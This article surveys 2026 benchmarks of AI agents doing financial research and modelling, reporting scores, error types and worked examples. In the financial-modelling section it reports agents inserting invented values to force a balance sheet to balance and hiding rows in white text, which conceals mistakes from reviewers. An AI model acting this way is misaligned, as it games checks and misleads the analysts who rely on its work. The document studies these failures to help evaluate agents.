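Grok 4 averaged 68.9 per cent over the three tasks, and the experts averaged 75.0 per cent. On the questions about Greater China, the best product, ByteDance's DouBao, scored 54.2 per cent and the experts 88.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues tested 21 models and products in August 2025, so the agents' scores are well out of date. The human scores are still useful because experts with search tools got almost half of the complex global questions wrong. This suggests that an agent's shortfall from 100 per cent on such a test is a poor guide to how it compares with an analyst.

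Models without search scored zero on the time-sensitive global questions. In a comparison of four models, adding search raised the average score by 40.8 points on time-sensitive data and 29.0 on historical lookups, but by only 8.1 on complex investigations. Many of these investigations need a long series of data, such as 184 monthly returns, which is hard to collect with a search engine.

Some products answered historical questions from memory without searching. Most took company figures from news articles instead of filings, so they missed details that articles rarely report, such as prepaid expenses. Others found a valid source but copied the wrong item, such as an opening price instead of a closing price.

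### When each search depends on the last

In *FinHopper*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied questions in which an agent must find one answer before it can look for the next. For example, it may have to work out whether Apple or NVIDIA had the higher net income in a certain quarter, then find that company's share price on a given day. Each step is called a hop. If the agent picks the wrong company at the first hop, its final answer can be wrong even if it carries out the second hop correctly.

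The benchmark has 200 questions, mostly about Chinese markets, that take one to six hops to answer. A correct final answer earns full marks, while a wrong one can earn up to half marks for correct intermediate answers. Without public search tools, no model scored above 8.1 per cent overall.

| | One hop | Three hops | Six hops | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 81.3% | 70.2% | 31.1% | 67.3% |
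| Human experts | 94.0% | 84.6% | 64.4% | 81.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best model overall, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on six-hop questions, at 38.0 per cent. There are only 21 of these questions, so each is worth almost five points and the order of the models at that depth is uncertain. The gap between models and people is much larger than five points.

Small errors add up quickly over six hops. An agent with an 81.3 per cent chance of getting each hop right would complete all six 29 per cent of the time, and a person with a 94 per cent chance would do so 69 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the actual scores, but those scores overstate how often the final answer was right because they include partial credit. For example, nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.2's 9.3 per cent score on six hops was partial credit.

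Wu and colleagues also read a sample of traces and looked for the first serious error in each failure. In 38 per cent of cases it was bad planning, such as tackling the steps in an impossible order or repeating a search that had already failed. Misuse of tools accounted for 31 per cent, invented facts for 17 per cent and misreading the results for 14 per cent. Many of these failures involve both the agent's control of the search and the quality of the search engine, so retrieval and workflow are hard to separate on long questions.

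### Sources that are wrong, closed or revised

A web search may return ten pages with the same revenue figure, but if nine of them copied the tenth, an agent that counts ten separate confirmations will be too confident. The company's filing is the authoritative source for a figure it has reported, so a reviewer should check whether the agent opened the filing or relied on a page that repeated the number. Professional databases are more reliable than most websites, but Hu and colleagues found inconsistencies and calculation errors even in well-known ones. Two databases can also give different values without either being wrong, because they define measures such as the price-to-earnings ratio differently.

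Analysts often use paid databases that an agent on the open web cannot read. The agent may instead use a free summary or an old public figure. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3 per cent on the time-sensitive questions in FinSearchComp through its own website and 69.2 per cent through Tencent's YuanBao, which adds a financial data tool. It scored 14 per cent on complex investigations through both services. The services may differ in other ways, but these results suggest that access to data helps most with questions about a single current number.

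Data can also change after publication, as governments revise economic statistics and companies restate their accounts. If a question is about what was known in April 2025, an agent searching in December 2026 may find a newer figure that is more accurate but does not answer the question. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a range of answers, naming a reference date in the question or avoiding figures that are likely to change. In a trace, a source published after the question's cut-off date is the warning sign. Analysts may want either the original or the revised figure, so an agent should give the publication date with the number.

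## Taking figures from the source and showing where they came from

An agent can open the right filing and copy every digit of a figure correctly but still misread what the figure means. In a financial table, that meaning depends on the row label, the column heading, the units stated above the table and sometimes a nearby note.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tests this step on its own by giving models three pages with each question. The 1,000 questions cover recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large American companies. For 875 questions, one of the three pages contains the answer. The model has to give the number and its scale (such as thousands or millions), name the page and quote the passage that contains the number. A program then checks that the quote is on the page and that the number is in the quote.

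Ten models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, gave a correct answer with a valid quote between 17.1 and 82.7 per cent of the time. They also gave 944 wrong answers that passed all the program's checks. In 57 per cent of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. In another 30 per cent, the model found the right row but took a figure from the wrong column or period, and in the remaining 13 per cent it used the wrong item. The models did best on current figures in the main financial statements (79.2 per cent correct) and much worse on business segments (46.0 per cent) and numbers in running text (41.4 per cent).

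One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to 30 September 2025. The row in the filing reads (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145, in millions of dollars, with brackets marking negative numbers. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model in the test, quoted this row but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145. The columns probably show the third quarter of 2026 and of 2025, followed by the first nine months of each year, so the model seems to have used the nine-month figure for 2026. The quote is genuine and contains the model's answer, so a reader who checked only that the number was in the row would have missed the error.

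### Right digits, wrong meaning

Much stronger models make the same kinds of mistake. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings. It checked separately whether each number matched the digits in its source and whether the number referred to what the agent said it did. Depending on the agent, 67.5 to 81.8 per cent of the faulty claims passed the first check but failed the second, an error the paper calls "right number, wrong account".

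| Error | What the agent reported | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Part taken for the whole | The Point72 group held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive | One member firm's holding; the group held 2,854,645 |
| Wrong row | ExxonMobil's current debt was $4,892 million | Only the long-term debt due within a year; current debt was $4,955 million |
| Wrong period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026 | The first-quarter figure; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
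| Wrong unit | An amount in JPMorgan's table of deferred executive pay was $0.54 million | $542, in a column printed in dollars |

An analyst would probably notice that 256 shares is an implausibly small holding for a large investment group. The ExxonMobil error is only 1.3 per cent, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions, because most of the test concerns investment managers' shareholdings and executives' deferred pay, where the labels are unusually hard to follow. The count also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which is closer to a failure of synthesis.

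A page may not include all the information needed to interpret a figure on it. Large investment managers list their holdings on Form 13F, which gave values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and has given them in dollars since. A holding worth $5 million would appear as 5,000 in a report filed in November 2022 and as 5,000,000 in one filed the following February, so an agent that ignored the change would report a thousandfold increase.

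Amendments to Form 13F are also easy to misread. Some replace the earlier list of holdings, while others add to it. If the original report lists 1,000 shares in a company and an amendment lists 200, the manager held either 200 or 1,200, depending on the type of amendment. An agent that reads only the original will report 1,000, which is wrong in both cases.

Missing a note can cause similar errors. For example, a query for Netflix's repurchase table may not return the paragraph about the stock split. Nandula also found 30 questions for which the page with the answer did not state the units. Excluding them lowered the share of scale and unit errors only from 57 to 54 per cent, so models that made these errors usually had the information they needed and misused it.

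An agent can also choose the wrong table within the right filing. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent answering a question about how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. The agent queried a table of total income before tax instead of one of income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent.

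### Scanned pages

Recent filings on EDGAR contain machine-readable text, so an agent rarely has to decipher the digits, but older financial records often exist only as scans. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury publications. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8 per cent of its attempts. Misread digits caused 36 per cent of failures, more than any other problem. They affected 7 per cent of answers from clear scans and 56 per cent of answers from very blurry ones.

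One question asked for the balance in the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945, excluding a separate account for railway workers. The agent had to take the subtotal, because the total includes the railway account. The correct figure is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in "298" is faint and looks like a 6. The agent read it as a 6 in 16 of the 30 attempts and gave the correct figure in only 11.

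A $2,000 error in $6.7 billion would not matter to most analysts, but the same misreading of a leading digit would. The agents could have found the correct balance by subtracting withdrawals from receipts, which are both on the same page.

### Supported and true

In seven of the Treasury questions, the agents could read the printed figure, but it did not match the other numbers in its table. For example, the printed subtotal for the Census Bureau's spending in fiscal 1979 is $50,521,194.74, but the rows add up to $50,531,194.75. Agents answered these seven questions correctly in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 41 per cent for the rest, and most of the failures repeated the printed figure. In 30 of the failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, and one agent wrote down the correct total but said it was using the printed figure.

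That answer is grounded but false. An analyst could defend quoting the official document, but should at least mention that the table does not add up.

Grounding and truth therefore need separate checks. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He et al., 2026), a test based on real financial requests, breaks each answer into individual factual claims and has a language model audit each one. The auditor first searches the agent's trace for support, which can come from retrieved text, tool results or calculations based on them, but not from the agent's own reasoning. It then decides whether the claim is true, using outside sources if the trace is not enough.

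| Outcome | Support in the trace? | Is the claim true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | True, false or uncertain | Inflation averaged roughly 3 per cent a year from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | True | The cost of capital includes both interest on debt and the return that shareholders demand |
| Unverified | No | Uncertain | Core property assets yield 5 to 5.5 per cent when interest rates are high |
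| Hallucinated | No | False | Pop Mart's share price had risen 16.6 per cent since the start of the year |

An agent can pick up an error from its source. One agent was asked about the second chapter of *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham's book on investing. It found reading notes that gave average inflation as 3 per cent and repeated the figure. The book gives a historical average of about 2.5 per cent and uses 3 per cent as an assumption about the future. The agent's claim still counts as grounded, because the mistake came from the notes.

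The claim about Pop Mart, a Chinese toy company, counts as hallucinated even though the agent had retrieved the right data. A JPMorgan report in its trace said the shares were down 18 per cent for the year at HK$153.70, which implies they started the year at about HK$187. The latest price was HK$155.10, a fall of about 17 per cent. The agent's figure is nearly the right size, so the agent may have dropped a minus sign. "Hallucinated" can therefore describe careless reading as well as invention.

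The property claim remained unverified because the auditor could neither confirm the claimed yield range nor rule it out. Most of the yields the auditor found were above 5.5 per cent, but a few of the best properties had sold at yields near 5 per cent.

Ungrounded claims are often true because models learn a great deal in training. A model can define "cost of capital" correctly without looking it up, for example. Between 43 and 91 per cent of the ungrounded claims in *AgenticFinBench* were true, depending on the model and harness. Some agents' traces were also incomplete, so a claim could look ungrounded only because the document behind it was missing from the trace.

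A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that an agent's answers are accurate, because the rate excludes false claims that the agent copied from a bad source and claims that the auditor could not confirm or refute.

### An evidence chain, step by step

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence in an answer as well as the answer itself. More than 50 finance experts wrote the questions for this benchmark, and a second expert solved each one from scratch. Fewer than one in ten of the proposed questions passed the review, leaving 123. The experts broke the expected answers into 701 checks, weighted so that each question is worth 100 points. The checks cover finding the information, identifying suitable sources, and calculating and stating the answer.

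To answer one question, an agent must calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all American social media advertising revenue. The first figure comes from Meta's results, and the second from an annual report by the accounting firm PwC and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association.

| Step | What it tests | Points |
|---|---|---|
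| Identify Meta's official results for 2025 | Sources | 10 |
| Identify the IAB/PwC report for 2025 | Sources | 10 |
| Find Meta's four quarterly figures: $18.259, $20.045, $21.331 and $25.643 billion | Information | 30 |
| Find the industry total: $117.70 billion | Information | 20 |
| Add the four quarters: $85.278 billion | Calculation and answer | 10 |
| Divide 85.278 by 117.70 to get 72.45 per cent | Calculation and answer | 10 |
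| State the result as 72.45 per cent, correctly rounded | Calculation and answer | 10 |

A reader can check the result in a few minutes by comparing five figures with two documents and redoing one sum and one division.

The chain also shows that Meta's figure includes Canada, while the industry total covers only the United States. The question is about this ratio, so 72.45 per cent is correct, but it overstates Meta's share of the American market. Someone who saw only the final number could easily mistake it for that share.

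### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in September 2026, giving each the same web search, page reader and Python environment for calculations. Claude Opus 5 had the highest partial-credit score, 87.61 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest all-pass score, 71.54 per cent (88 of the 123 questions), three questions ahead of Claude Opus 5.

Each model was run only once, with a setting that makes its output vary from run to run, so a lead of three questions could disappear in a second run. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were missing and counted as failures, so its score partly reflects technical faults.

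The language model GLM-5.1 graded the answers. Eight finance experts checked a sample of 50 graded answers, and their agreement with the model was strong, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

All 15 models scored lower on calculation and answers than on finding information. The gap ranged from 5.27 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21.80 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding the right data does not guarantee a correct calculation or report.

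Agents' lower scores for calculation do not show that calculation is the harder step, because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an agent copies one of Meta's quarterly figures wrongly but makes no other mistake. It loses the 30 points for the quarterly figures, which leaves it 20 of the 50 points for information. It also loses all 30 points for calculation, because the wrong figure makes the sum, the ratio and the final percentage wrong, even though the agent's arithmetic was correct.

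Guan and colleagues used a language model to classify 190 failed attempts at financial questions. The model attributed 76.3 per cent to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only 1.1 per cent to faulty arithmetic or signs. No person checked these labels, and the largest category mixes documents the agent never found with figures it misread. But the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the wrong totals came from wrong inputs. A further 16.8 per cent of the failures involved the wrong definition, method or interpretation, which FinFIRST would often also count under calculation and answers.

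### Correct answers without complete evidence

Wang and colleagues also measure how often a correct answer lacks some of its evidence. For most questions, an answer counts as correct if it passes every check on calculation and the final answer, and as fully supported if it also passes the remaining checks. For simple lookups, which need no calculation, an answer counts as correct if the model finds the right information. Five questions do not divide this way and are excluded, leaving 118 questions and 1,770 attempts across the 15 models.

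The unsupported-correct rate is:

Correct answers with incomplete evidence ÷ all correct answers = 201 ÷ 1,150 = 17.48 per cent

The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.70 per cent (8 of 92 correct answers), and highest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 34.62 per cent (27 of 78). Even with one run each, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5's rate was 9.89 per cent, a difference of one answer from GPT-5.6 Sol.

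"Unsupported" here means only that the final answer doesn't show its evidence. It doesn't mean the answer is ungrounded, because the grader receives the answer without the trace and can't check whether the agent had evidence. An agent would fail a check if it read the IAB/PwC report but didn't name it, and could pass if it named the report without opening it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 81.19 per cent for finding information but only 66.62 per cent for identifying sources, so poor citation probably explains much of its high unsupported rate.

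The rate also leaves out some of the least supported answers. If an agent answered the Meta question with only "72.45 per cent", it would fail the checks for the sum and the division, so the answer would count as wrong even though the number is right. The share of correct final numbers that lack complete evidence is therefore probably higher than 17.48 per cent.

### Is a correct but unsupported answer a failure?

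A credit analyst who has to sign off a report cannot tell whether an unsupported number is correct without finding the sources and repeating the calculation, which is most of what the agent was supposed to do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that people who use language models for knowledge-intensive work often care more about whether they can verify a claim than about whether it is correct. This makes sense for someone who has no other way to find out which claims are correct.

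Other readers do not need to check the figures. Someone who wants a rough idea of Meta's size before a meeting loses nothing if a correct figure is uncited, and a small error would do little harm. Some claims hardly need a source for any reader. Citing a source for the meaning of "cost of capital" would only clutter a report for bankers.

A correct answer without complete evidence can still be useful to a casual reader, but it saves an analyst less work than a fully supported one. A benchmark can serve both by reporting how often answers are correct and, separately, how often they are both correct and fully supported. In FinFIRST, the models gave correct answers in 65 per cent of the 1,770 attempts and correct answers with complete evidence in 54 per cent. The second figure is the better guide for a firm whose staff must be able to defend each number.

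Some evidence in an answer does little to show that the answer is right. Of the models' 620 wrong or missing answers, 467 (75 per cent) earned credit for part of the research. A wrong answer may name the correct filing and quote several correct figures, so a reader should check each step through to the result, including the row, column, period and unit as well as the digits.

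## Combining the evidence into an answer

An agent that has found every document and read every figure correctly still has to choose a formula, make the figures comparable, answer every part of the question and reach a conclusion that follows from the evidence. Agents with a calculator rarely make arithmetic errors, but they more often choose the wrong calculation. In the failed attempts that Guan and colleagues classified, wrong definitions, methods and interpretations far outnumbered arithmetic errors. Suppose a company earns a 10 per cent profit margin on sales of $900 million in one division and 30 per cent on $100 million in another. An agent could average the two margins and get 20 per cent without any arithmetic error, but the company's margin is 12 per cent, because it made $120 million on sales of $1 billion.

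### Twelve months of revenue

Analysts often want a company's revenue for the last twelve months, since its latest annual report may be many months old. They usually have to calculate it from several reports. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December. Its revenue was $1,000 million last year, including $480 million in the first half, and $560 million in the first half of this year.

1,000 + 560 − 480 = 1,080

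Subtracting 480 removes January to June of last year from the annual figure, leaving 520 for July to December. Adding 560 for January to June of this year completes the twelve months.

An agent might instead double the latest half-year and report 1,120. This is an annualised figure, an estimate of a full year's revenue if the second half matches the first. Here it is only 3.7 per cent too high, but for a toy shop that makes most of its sales before Christmas, it would be far too low. Analysts use annualised figures, especially for fast-growing companies, but it is a mistake to present one as revenue for the last twelve months.

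The right formula can also give a wrong answer if the company has changed what it counts. Suppose it sold a division this spring and left that division out of both half-years in its latest report. Last year's first half is now 450 instead of 480, but the annual report's figure of 1,000 still includes the division. The formula then gives 1,110, which mixes results with and without the division, even though the agent could cite a genuine filing for all three inputs.

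An agent can use the wrong period and still get the right number. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) tested agents on spreadsheet tasks, many of them from financial modelling competitions. In one task, an agent from Anthropic had to add up four quarters of earnings, but the period it chose was off by one quarter. It still got the expected answer because the quarterly values were so close together. A check of only the final number would have missed the error, but the language model that graded the whole workbook detected it. The same formula would have given a wrong answer if earnings had varied more between quarters.

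### One ratio, two definitions

Analysts often compare the prices of companies of different sizes by dividing each company's enterprise value by its EBITDA. Enterprise value is the price of the whole business, calculated as the market value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of long-lived assets, such as machines and patents, over the years they are used.

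A company with an enterprise value of 5,000 and EBITDA of 500 has a ratio, or multiple, of 10.0. That 500 might be what remains after deducting 60 that the company paid its staff in shares. Many companies add this cost back to earnings because no cash has left the business. EBITDA then becomes 560, and the multiple falls to 8.9.

An agent comparing this company with an identical one might take "adjusted EBITDA" from one company's press release and calculate EBITDA for the other from its income statement. It would then compare 8.9 with 10.0 and conclude that the one with the adjusted figure is nearly 11 per cent cheaper, although both are worth the same. Checking the figures against their sources would not reveal the problem, because both are correct. The agent has to check what each figure includes. American companies that publish a non-GAAP figure must also reconcile it with the nearest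 GAAP one, so this information is usually available.

Enterprise value can also vary. Suppose the company rents its shops for 80 a year and owes 400 in future lease payments. An analyst can treat the rent as a running cost, which gives 5,000 ÷ 500 = 10.0, or treat the leases as debt and take the rent out of costs, which gives 5,400 ÷ 580 = 9.3. Both methods are consistent. An agent that adds the lease debt to enterprise value but leaves the rent in costs gets 10.8, which matches neither.

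The periods must match too. If the company expects EBITDA of 600 next year, its multiple on next year's earnings is 8.3. Comparing that with another company's multiple on last year's earnings makes the first company look cheap only because the periods differ. Bankers rarely spell out these choices when they ask for a set of multiples.

### From one sum to thousands

A financial model is a spreadsheet that estimates a company's future results or its value from assumptions the user can change. It may contain thousands of linked cells, and an error in one can spread to many others.

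*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 modelling tasks, such as assessing a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. Agents had to find the filings online and build the spreadsheet from scratch, using a command line and a computer desktop. Finance experts graded ten of the tasks, which other experts had also completed.

| | Average score | Average time | Workbooks not worth repairing |
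|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 58 minutes | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 43 minutes | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. With so few tasks, its average could easily shift by a few points. Newer models have also replaced both agents. The last column is perhaps the most useful to a firm, because a workbook that someone has to rebuild saves little time, even if the agent produced it quickly.

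Both agents were good at extracting information and explaining their general approach. They were much worse at building a spreadsheet that another person could use. They often typed in results instead of formulas. A workbook like this can look finished and even show the right valuation, but the valuation won't change if a manager lowers the growth assumption from 5 to 3 per cent.

The agents also linked forecasts to the wrong periods and left out checks the task required. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with missing labels and white text on a white background, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function. Others made the balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, invented values. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity, so a gap between the two means there is a mistake somewhere, and filling the gap with an invented number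 hides that mistake from analysts.

The human experts had different weaknesses. Their formulas worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic. For example, they assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average despite a visible trend. A reviewer can question such an assumption and change it in seconds.

Because the agents in this test had to find their own data, some of the lost marks may come from poor retrieval. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) largely removes that possibility by supplying the source files. It asks for workbooks that would take a junior banker at least five hours to build. The agent fills in a template for half of the test and starts with an empty workbook for the rest. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67 per cent.

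When Claude Fable 5.1 started from an empty workbook, it passed 89 per cent of the formula checks and 81 per cent of the presentation checks, but only 64 per cent of the number checks. Nearly every other model shows the same pattern. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong value. If an agent enters the wrong revenue for the first year of a forecast and then writes ten correct formulas that depend on it, that one mistake will make it fail ten number checks, even though it passes all ten formula checks.

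Agents score lowest on financial models that need long chains of calculation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87 per cent on summaries of data supplied by a company for sale, but 70 per cent on discounted cash flow valuations and on leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer pays mostly with borrowed money. Yen and colleagues also found that agents' performance fell sharply once a task needed more than a few linked calculations.

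The high formula scores seem to conflict with Krumdick and colleagues' complaint about typed-in values. Newer models explain only part of the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, about as old as the agents in *FrontierFinance*, passed 82 per cent of Vals AI's formula checks. A workbook can pass most of its checks and still be useless if the remaining errors are in important cells. Grading may also contribute, because Vals AI uses a language model to apply its rubric, and Krumdick and colleagues found that their own model judge consistently gave agents higher marks than the human experts did.

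### Reports that contradict themselves

An equity research report forecasts a company's results, estimates what its shares are worth and recommends whether to buy, hold or sell them. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at JPMorgan Chase compared professional reports with ones written by agents. They collected 100 professional reports from two research firms, covering 25 large American companies in two quarters of 2025. They had research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write equivalent reports, with detailed instructions on what to include. GPT-5 graded the quality of the writing and analysis from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In a small trial beforehand, it had agreed with human experts on 80 per cent of paired comparisons.

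The table compares the better-rated of the two firms with whichever agent did best on each measure.

| | Professionals | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 4 | 2.84 | 2.31 (Google) |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% (xAI) |
| Error in operating income forecasts | 5.3% | 16.8% (OpenAI) |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% (Google) |
| Share price moved as recommended within six months | 53.3% | 76.9% (OpenAI) |

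The professionals were clearly better at analysis and at forecasting revenue and operating income, but much worse at forecasting free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. They were also worse at predicting which way the share price would move, though the other firm's analysts were right 83.3 per cent of the time, ahead of every agent. These differences may be mostly luck, because each percentage is based on a few dozen recommendations at most.

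The agents may also have had an unfair advantage. Haque and colleagues generated all the agents' reports after the professionals had published theirs, and sometimes after the company had announced the results being forecast. They told the agents to use only earlier sources, and nearly all the sources the agents cited were earlier ones, but an agent could have seen later news in a search without citing it. On the other hand, the agents date from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

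The contradictions within the agents' reports are harder to explain away. One report's stated assumption was revenue growth of 8 per cent a year from 2022 to 2029, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250.0 billion, which is 9.9 per cent a year. Growth of 8 per cent would have produced about $221 billion. Another report valued a company on the assumption that its operating margin would settle between 32 and 34 per cent, but its forecast table showed margins above 35 per cent in 2028 and 2029.

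In both cases, the valuation does not follow from the forecast printed beside it. Haque and colleagues found almost no contradictions of this kind in the professional reports. They suspect that the agents research each section separately and never make the sections agree. Comparing the text with the tables would catch these errors without any outside source.

The agents also tended to give a single target price, while professionals explained what could change their minds. One professional report valued a company at $175 a share if an antitrust case went badly and $266 if its search business stayed dominant. An agent's report gave a target of $210 without a range. That figure might be a sensible central estimate, but it would not help an investor decide how much to worry about the antitrust case.

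### When an agent decides from a summary

Agents often work from summaries because filings are long. The query tool in Vals AI's harness, for example, returns a model's reply about a filing, and in larger systems one agent may summarise a document for another. Even if every statement in a summary is correct, the summary can lead to a different conclusion from the original.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often this happens. They took 300 of management's discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. All came from companies in the S&P 100 index in 2025. They used GPT-5.4 Mini to reduce each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 per cent of its original length.

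Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then received either the full text or the summary. They classified the document by whether it pointed to a share return in the next quarter below −5 per cent, between −5 and 5 per cent, or above 5 per cent. The three classes roughly correspond to sell, hold and buy, although the models were instructed to ignore the share price and any other outside information about the company.

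Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often the decision changed when a model simply reread the full text. In *Flippin' heck* (2026), the investment strategist Joachim Klement reports this rate only for Gemini, at about 11 per cent for filings and 9 per cent for calls.

| How often the decision changed | Filings | Earnings calls |
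|---|---|---|
| Gemini, rereading the full text | about 11% | about 9% |
| Gemini, reading the summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of both models, rereading the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Average of both models, reading the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |

These figures imply that Claude changed its decision 2 or 3 per cent of the time when it reread the full text. When it read summaries instead, it changed its decision for 29.9 per cent of filings and 25.9 per cent of calls, about as often as Gemini. Random variation therefore cannot explain most of the changes. The count includes any change of label, although Klement describes the changes as switches between buy and sell. A change from hold to buy, for example, would often matter less.

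The summaries mostly lost context. Lee and colleagues had a language model split the filings into individual facts and label each one. Headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, give the main signal. Context facts, such as the rise coming from a one-off sale, help the reader interpret that signal. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters* describes an investor's similar experience with summaries that kept information that seemed interesting but missed dull details that mattered.

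A Lockheed Martin earnings call shows how this can change a decision. Management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme, was still too uncertain to quantify, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes that had already lost money. When a summary listed Golden Dome among the "main new upside" and left out the warning, Gemini's decision was bullish. It was neutral with the full transcript and with a summary that kept both the uncertainty and the warning.

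Restoring the missing context to the summaries brought back the original decision in 37 per cent of the filings where it had changed, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when the same number of random or unimportant facts was added. Lost context therefore explains some of the changes, but most of the decisions stayed changed after it was restored. Asking the summariser to keep the comparisons and caveats that gave each point its meaning reduced the share of filings where the decision changed from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent, still about three times the rate for rereading.

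A changed decision is not necessarily worse, because the decision based on the full text may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary summaries lose useful information. In a commercial system that forecasts share returns, the correlation between forecast and actual returns was about an eighth lower when the system used ordinary summaries instead of full documents. But forecasts from more carefully chosen summaries did 8.3 per cent better than those from the full documents, so more text does not always help.

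### Facts that are found but not used

Giving the agent the whole document avoids the losses from summarising, but the agent may still not use an important fact. In an early draft, *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested this by inserting an invented risk, such as a large legal settlement or a limit set by a lender, into filings from 12 American companies. They measured how much the risk raised a model's estimated probability that an investor should sell, compared with neutral text of the same length. They then added more and more unrelated text around the risk.

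In a 2,000-token document, the risk raised the probability of a sell recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. Its effect became too small to distinguish from that of neutral text at a length between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. But even at 128,000 tokens, the longest length tested, the model could state the risk correctly for all 12 companies when asked about it directly. An agent could therefore quote a lender's limit accurately in its report and still recommend the shares without taking the limit into account.

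The risk still changed a larger model's output by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, so stronger models seem to have the problem less severely or only in longer documents. Splitting the filing into parts and summarising each one made the problem worse. The summaries left out the risk, so its effect disappeared even in the shortest documents.

When Liu and Liu placed a short, structured statement of the risk just before the decision, its effect at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points, more than twice the original response in the short document. That could be a correction or an overreaction, since it is hard to say how large the effect should be. The experiment shows that the same fact can carry very different weight depending on where it appears, which is a problem whichever weight is right.

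### Mistake or difference of opinion?

Two careful analysts can reach different conclusions from the same filings, so an answer that differs from the expert's is not always wrong. For example, the company with an enterprise value of 5,000 has EBITDA of 500 and share-based pay of 60, while a competitor with the same enterprise value has EBITDA of 520 and share-based pay of 10.

| | Company | Competitor | Which looks cheaper? |
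|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay counted as a cost | 10.0 | 9.6 | Competitor |
| Share-based pay added back | 8.9 | 9.4 | Company |

Some analysts add stock pay back because it uses no cash. Others count it as a cost because new shares reduce existing shareholders' stakes and because the company would otherwise pay its staff more in cash. Counting it as a cost seems better here because the two companies rely on it to such different degrees, but a competent analyst could defend either row of the table. Comparing 8.9 with 9.6 would be a mistake, because it applies a different rule to each company.

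Recommendations also depend on how large a margin of safety the analyst wants. In some of the professional reports that Haque and colleagues studied, a share with low uncertainty must trade at least 18 per cent below its estimated value to be recommended, and one with medium uncertainty at least 28 per cent below. A share valued at $100 that trades at $80 is therefore a "buy" if its uncertainty is low, but not if it is medium. Under the simpler rule that Haque and colleagues used to turn valuations into recommendations, it is a "buy" in both cases.

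Automatic graders can mistake differences like these for errors. When Haque and colleagues had a language model check the professionals' claims, it marked 4.72 per cent of one firm's claims as wrong. In the ones the researchers examined, the cause was generally rounding or conflicting evidence. One professional report, for instance, gave CVS Health's operating income for 2023 as $14,599 million, while the company reported $13,743 million. The difference of $856 million equals the sum of two unusual costs in CVS's accounts for that year, a $507 million restructuring charge and a $349 million loss on assets held for sale. The analysts most likely excluded these to show what the business earns in a normal year. A label such as "before restructuring and losses on assets held for sale" would have made it clear to both the reader and the grader that both figures were right.

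## Whether a different workflow helps

An agent that has opened the wrong Netflix filing can still reach the right answer if it notices the mistake and goes back. Whether it goes back depends partly on its workflow, the rule that determines its next step. If bad workflows caused most failures on financial questions, firms could prevent those failures by changing the workflow, without waiting for better models or search.

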